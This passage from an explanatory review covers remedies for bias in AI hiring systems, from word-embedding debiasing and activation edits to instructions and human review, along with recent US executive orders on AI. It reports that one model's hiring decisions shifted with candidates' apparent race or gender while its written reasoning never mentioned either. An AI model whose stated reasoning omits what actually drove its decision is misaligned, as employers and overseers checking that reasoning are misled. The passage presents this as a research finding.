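A second order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, followed in July 2025. It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and in December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance on how to apply it. One of the order's examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Founding Fathers. Supporters argue that a government shouldn't pay for models that distort facts to satisfy an ideology. Critics object that officials will decide what counts as neutral, and that companies may drop legitimate work on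 bias to protect their contracts. The order covers only government purchases, so it doesn't change what employers may do.

Another order, in December 2025, set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It singles out Colorado's law, on the grounds that a ban on algorithmic discrimination may force models to produce false results. That could happen if a developer complied by making a model misreport facts about groups. But an employer can also comply by not using a group average to decide about an applicant, which requires no false output. After *Manhart*, actuaries could still publish life tables showing that women live longer, and the department could still use them to estimate its pension costs.

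## Trials of ways to keep learned stereotypes out of decisions

An employer that is not allowed to judge people by group averages needs software that doesn't do so either, but no known method guarantees this. Researchers have tried intervening at almost every stage, from how words are represented as numbers to how a person approves the final decision.

### Removing gender from word embeddings

In the best-known early attempt, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues tried to remove gender stereotypes from the Google News embedding while leaving the rest of its content intact. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues criticised this attempt as "fairness through blindness".

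The researchers first looked for a direction in the embedding that corresponds to gender. They took ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and subtracted one word's numbers from the other's. The ten differences were similar but not identical, partly because some words have other uses, such as "man" in "man a station". They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to find the single direction that accounted for most of the variation.

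Next, they had to decide which words should keep their gender. "Queen" and "brother" are gendered by definition, but "nurse" is not. The researchers picked out 218 gendered words with the help of dictionary definitions, and a classifier extended the list to 6,449 of the embedding's three million entries. They treated all other words as neutral and removed the gender component from each:

new vector = (w − (w · g) g) / length of (w − (w · g) g)

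Here w is the word's vector, g is the gender direction, and w · g measures how far it extends in that direction. For example, an invented embedding might have three numbers per word, with the first representing gender. If "nurse" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), removing the gender component leaves (0, 0.8, 0), and restoring the original length gives (0, 1, 0).

The last step equalised pairs of gendered words. In the original embedding, "babysit" was much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather". The researchers gave "grandmother" and "grandfather" the same numbers in everything except gender and placed them equally far on either side of neutral, so that "babysit" was equally close to both. This also erases some legitimate differences, such as the use of "grandfather", but not "grandmother", as a verb in phrases like "grandfather a regulation".

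To test the result, Bolukbasi and colleagues generated 150 analogies of the form "she is to X as he is to Y" and showed each to ten online workers in the United States. Of the original analogies, 19 percent struck at least half of the workers as stereotyped, compared with 6 percent after the change. The embedding originally completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", but after the change it answered "physician". Its scores on three standard quality tests changed by less than half a point.

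In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed that most of the gender information was still there. Suppose that "receptionist" is (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) in the invented embedding and becomes (0, 0.8, 0.6). Neither "nurse" nor "receptionist" now leans towards "she", but their cosine similarity has only fallen from 0.87 to 0.80. Stereotypically female words therefore remain close to one another, as do stereotypically male ones.

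Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male and 500 most female words from the original embedding and had a program sort them into two clusters, using only the debiased vectors. The clusters matched the original gender associations of 92.5 percent of the words. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words, and it predicted the original associations of 4,000 others with 88.9 percent accuracy. The classifier reached 96.5 percent on a second type of debiased embedding, whose makers had tried to put all gender information in one number that users could discard.

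A program that screens résumés without data on anyone's sex could therefore still learn from past decisions to give higher scores to words in the male cluster. Gonen and Goldberg didn't test whether this happens. They also chose the most strongly gendered words, where traces of gender were most likely to survive. Their results show that information about gender is available, but whether a program uses it depends on what its developers train it to predict.

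Dwyer, Francis and Tyagi (2025), in *A Pilot Study into Bias in Natural Language Processing*, tested the method more broadly for the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, removing gender, ethnicity, age, disability, region and socioeconomic background in turn from six embeddings. The number of biased analogies rose from 85 to 197. Those about disability rose from 28 to 78, while those about gender fell only from 15 to 14. Many other answers became nonsense. One debiased embedding gave "unemployed" for ten of the 15 analogies about rich and poor people. In every embedding, a classifier could still recover the original associations with more than 77 percent accuracy.

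Part of this failure may come from how the researchers used the method. The method relies on finding one direction that captures a characteristic, and in nearly all of these embeddings the direction explained less than 40 percent of the variation between word pairs, compared with about 60 percent for gender in the original work. Pairs such as "homeowner" and "renter" differ in more than social class. Removing six directions one after another may also do more damage than removing one. Even so, the pilot gives developers little reason to use the method for anything other than gender.

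### Hiding names and labels

Employers can also hide an applicant's name, sex and ethnicity from the system. This blocks one route to discrimination, since some models in the Bocconi study changed a résumé's score when only the gender label changed.

Proxies are the main reason that hiding labels isn't enough. Suppose each feature of a résumé indicates the applicant's sex correctly 60 percent of the time, independently of the others. A guess based on the majority of 11 features would be right about 75 percent of the time, and one based on 101 features about 98 percent. Real features overlap, so accuracy would rise more slowly. But a résumé contains hundreds of words, enough for a program to guess the gender behind most of the Bocconi résumés without any names.

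A single line on a résumé can sometimes affect which applicants a model favours. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added membership of a college's alumni technology network to résumés without names. The colleges included Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, and Georgetown and Emory, where most students are not Black. Several models favoured the applicants from the historically Black colleges, although the prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. The colleges also differ in prestige, so race may not be the only reason. But the preference shrank when the researchers suppressed the models' internal signal for race, which they had identified from texts that didn't involve these colleges.

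An employer could delete the colleges too, but would then lose information about applicants' education.

### Making a model more aware of race

Post-training might accidentally produce a kind of blindness. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B on questions about race. It tested them directly, by asking how far they agreed that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver", and indirectly, by asking them to match "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet".

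Post-training reduced agreement with the stereotypes from 49.6 to 8.1 percent, but the share of stereotyped pairings on the indirect task rose from 64.1 to 91.4 percent. An unbiased model would score about 50 percent on that task. The post-trained model scored 93.6 percent when the prompt made clear that "black" and "white" referred to colours, and 38.5 percent when names that suggest race replaced those words.

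Sun and colleagues suspected that the post-trained model processed "black" and "white" as colours and therefore didn't apply what it had learned about racial fairness. They tested this on a smaller version of Llama 3 using its activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They copied the activations for the two words from the matching task into a new prompt that asked whether a blank referred to race or colour. With the copied activations, the post-trained model was more likely to answer "colour" than "race", while the base model was about equally likely to give either answer.

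The researchers then made the smaller model more aware of race. Replacing its activations for "black" and "white" with ones from an explicitly racial context lowered the share of stereotyped pairings from 97.3 to 71.2 percent. Training it on 431 examples in which the words referred to people lowered the share to 42.4 percent. Agreement with openly stated stereotypes fell as well. But the training sometimes led the model to make positive remarks about race instead of answering the question. This happened in 16.8 percent of responses when they adjusted the whole model, and in 3.7 percent when they adjusted only the early stages of its processing.

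These results support the argument for awareness over blindness, but less strongly than the paper's title suggests. As with GPT-4's perfect score for "black", the pairings may partly reflect the word's use as a colour. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased if someone could plausibly read it as racial. By that standard post-training made the model worse, but the low score with names suggests that it did not make the model more hostile to Black people. The experiment also didn't test decisions about people. Its most useful finding is that a model may fail to apply a norm because it doesn't recognise that the norm covers the situation. This would also explain why models that were careful about race judged people harshly by their dialect.

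### Letting a model reason first

If a model sometimes fails to apply a norm, giving it time to work through a question might help. Apsel and Jones tested this with Bai and colleagues' task, in which a model sorts words between names such as Julia and Ben. A score of 0 means no bias and 1 is the maximum. The researchers ran each of 15 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health 50 times per model with reasoning and 50 times without.

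| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1 / o3) | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The scores for Claude and the OpenAI models fell by more than two thirds, while the small changes for Gemini and Llama could easily be due to chance. The Claude result is better evidence of the effect of reasoning than the OpenAI result, because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same Claude model. For OpenAI, they compared two models, which may also differ in other ways. Llama had no reasoning setting, so they asked it to think step by step. The lack of a setting might explain why Llama didn't improve, but Gemini had one and hardly improved either.

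The effect also depended on the stereotype. Reasoning reduced the association between race and guilt the most, then the one between gender and careers. It made almost no difference for skin tone or body weight. Apsel and Jones point out that words like "dark" and "thin" have ordinary meanings unrelated to people, so a model is less likely to treat them as sensitive. Sun and colleagues give much the same explanation for "black" and "white".

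Apsel and Jones ran a second experiment to test whether reasoning weakens learned associations in general. This was plausible because people get worse at some tasks that rely on picking up patterns when they have to explain their thinking, and earlier research had found something similar in language models. The experiment used neutral words that usually appear alongside positive or negative ones, such as "restore" (as in "restore peace") and "cause" (as in "cause damage"). The models tended to match these words with pleasant or unpleasant ones accordingly, and did so just as much with reasoning as without it.

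Since these associations didn't weaken, deliberation in general is unlikely to explain the drop in social bias. Apsel and Jones think reasoning instead brings in norms from post-training, which cover race and gender but not the verb "cause". The second experiment used only eight neutral words, so it is a narrower test than the first. The researchers also didn't analyse the text of the models' reasoning, which might have shown whether the models mentioned fairness. The lower scores don't show that the models would make fairer decisions, because a model that reasons may just be more likely to notice that a list of racial terms and insults is a test.

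### Instructions and internal edits

The easiest remedy is to tell a model not to discriminate. Gerszberg and colleagues instructed their hiring models to uphold the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion by judging all candidates fairly. In other runs, they asked the models to give reasons. Neither method reliably reduced gender bias. Asking for reasons also made the models 15 to 40 percent less likely to hire anyone, so a remedy can change who gets a job without making hiring decisions fairer.

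Karvonen and Marks suggest that instructions worked well in earlier studies because the tests were too simple. They gave models real IT résumés, changed the names, and tried four different warnings against discrimination. In a simple test, the warnings brought the gaps between groups close to zero. The researchers then added details that a real prompt might contain, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With a description of Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all showed racial gaps in interview rates of 6 to 9 percentage points. The gap for Mistral Small, an open model, grew from 2 to 11 points.

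All of these gaps favoured Black over white candidates and, where gender mattered, women over men. Meta's description contained phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, but removing those phrases made little difference. When the commercial models reasoned before deciding, the racial gap disappeared, but it returned when the researchers told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates.

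For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, but its written reasoning never mentioned either. An employer who checks only the reasoning would miss the bias in all of these decisions.

Karvonen and Marks also tried changing the models' activations. At each stage of processing, they averaged the activations for texts about people from two groups, such as Black and white people. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gave a direction u. They then moved every activation v to the midpoint b between the groups along that direction:

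new activation = v − (v · u − b) u

If texts about white people average 3 in this direction and texts about Black people average 1, the midpoint is 2. The edit sets the value to 2 for every applicant and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. In the four open models tested, the edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in all the realistic settings, and usually to below 1. It also worked when a college was the only clue to race. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

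This is close to what Bolukbasi and colleagues did with word embeddings, and Gonen and Goldberg's objection may apply here too, since traces of race could remain in other directions. However, Karvonen and Marks measured decisions, which did become more equal. A developer can also switch their edit on when a model screens résumés and off when the same model looks for sexism in job advertisements, which fits the argument for separating knowledge from action.

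The result seems to conflict with the work on Llama 3, where making a model more aware of race reduced bias. The models may have erred in different directions. If so, emphasising race helped Llama 3 because it had failed to apply a norm about race. The hiring models favoured Black candidates, perhaps because they applied such a norm too strongly, which would explain why suppressing information about race reduced their bias. Neither study tested this explanation, but if it is right, a developer would have to measure a model's bias in the actual task before choosing a remedy.

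The edit requires access to a model's internal workings, so an employer who rents a commercial model can't make it. Karvonen and Marks compared only Black candidates with white candidates, and men with women. Their prompts usually lacked a detailed job description, so they were still simpler than those many employers would use.

### Limits on selection rates

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and limit the gap between groups in its results. How much this worsens decisions depends on how good the model's predictions are. In an invented example, 100 people from each of two groups apply for 60 jobs. The model gives 40 people in group A and 20 in group B an 80 percent chance of doing well, and everyone else a 40 percent chance. If the employer hires the 60 strongest candidates, 48 should do well, but group B's hiring rate is only half of group A's, an impact ratio of 0.5.

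Hiring 33 people from group A and 27 from group B would satisfy the four-fifths rule. Seven people with a 40 percent chance of doing well would replace seven with an 80 percent chance, so the expected number who do well would fall from 48 to 45.2. But if past managers had rated everyone in group B too low, the next seven candidates in that group might be as good as the seven they replace, and following the rule would not lower the expected number. The model's predictions would be the same in both cases, so the employer can't use them to tell which one applies.

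Few trials have tested such limits. In the hiring game, the bonus for variety led to fewer successful hires when the groups really differed, and pymetrics' corrections still left adverse impact in some positions. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) reports that a purpose-built hiring model did well on both accuracy and fairness, and concludes that employers needn't give up one for the other. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show what employers would lose under a fixed limit on selection rates.

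A gender-balanced shortlist doesn't guarantee equal hiring. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, describe an earlier study in which people chose from gender-balanced shortlists generated by AI. Gender bias decreased in some professions but persisted in others where the people choosing had strong preferences.

### Human reviewers

Many companies and regulators rely on a person to catch a system's mistakes. But in the University of Washington experiment, which Wilson, Sim and colleagues published as *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), people largely copied a biased AI's choices. According to the summary in *BiasLab* (2026), a study of which way language models lean on workplace questions, people working alone in the same experiment chose candidates from different racial groups at equal rates. So choosing fair-minded reviewers would not have solved the problem.

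A reviewer who sees one case at a time is unlikely to notice a pattern. If a system recommends 60 of 100 candidates from one group and 40 of 100 equally good candidates from another, each recommendation may look reasonable, and the difference becomes visible only when someone compares the totals.

Better systems may also make reviewers less attentive. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when they had a better one. In other research they cite, recruiters trusted recommendations from human experts more than those from an AI, so people don't always defer to AI.

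Kaya and Bogers found a more favourable result when they analysed 58,765 real vacancies handled between 2023 and 2025 by Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Recruiters there search a database of more than 180,000 CVs with names, photographs, birth dates and gender hidden. Since 2023, an AI system has first suggested a list of candidates, which they can use or ignore. The researchers measured whether qualified men and women had the same chance of being on a list. Recruiters working alone produced fairer lists than the AI did. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the AI's suggestions and then searched for more candidates themselves.

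The recruiters chose which vacancies to use the suggestions for, partly based on the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill, so those vacancies may have differed from the rest in ways that affected the results. Jobindex also doesn't know who the employers hired. Still, the contrast with the Washington experiment suggests that the reviewers' role matters. Participants in Washington chose among candidates with the AI's recommendation in front of them, while the Danish recruiters could go back to the database and add people the AI had missed.

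### The remedies compared

| Remedy | What it changed | What it failed to change |
|---|---|---|
| Removing gender from embeddings | Stereotyped analogies fell from 19 to 6 percent | A classifier could still recover most words' gender associations |
| Hiding names and labels | The system can't use the label directly | Colleges and wording still act as proxies |
| Making a model more aware of race | Stereotyped word pairings fell from 97 to 42 percent | Some questions went unanswered; no test on decisions |
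| Reasoning first | Bias scores fell by over two thirds for Claude and OpenAI | Gemini, Llama and non-social associations |
| Instructions not to discriminate | Gaps nearly disappeared in simple tests | Gaps returned with realistic details |
| Editing activations | Gaps in interview rates fell below 2.5 points | Other groups untested; impossible without access to the model |
| Limits on selection rates | The gap between groups | Errors about individual applicants |
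| Human review | Fairer lists at Jobindex | People copied a biased AI in the Washington experiment |
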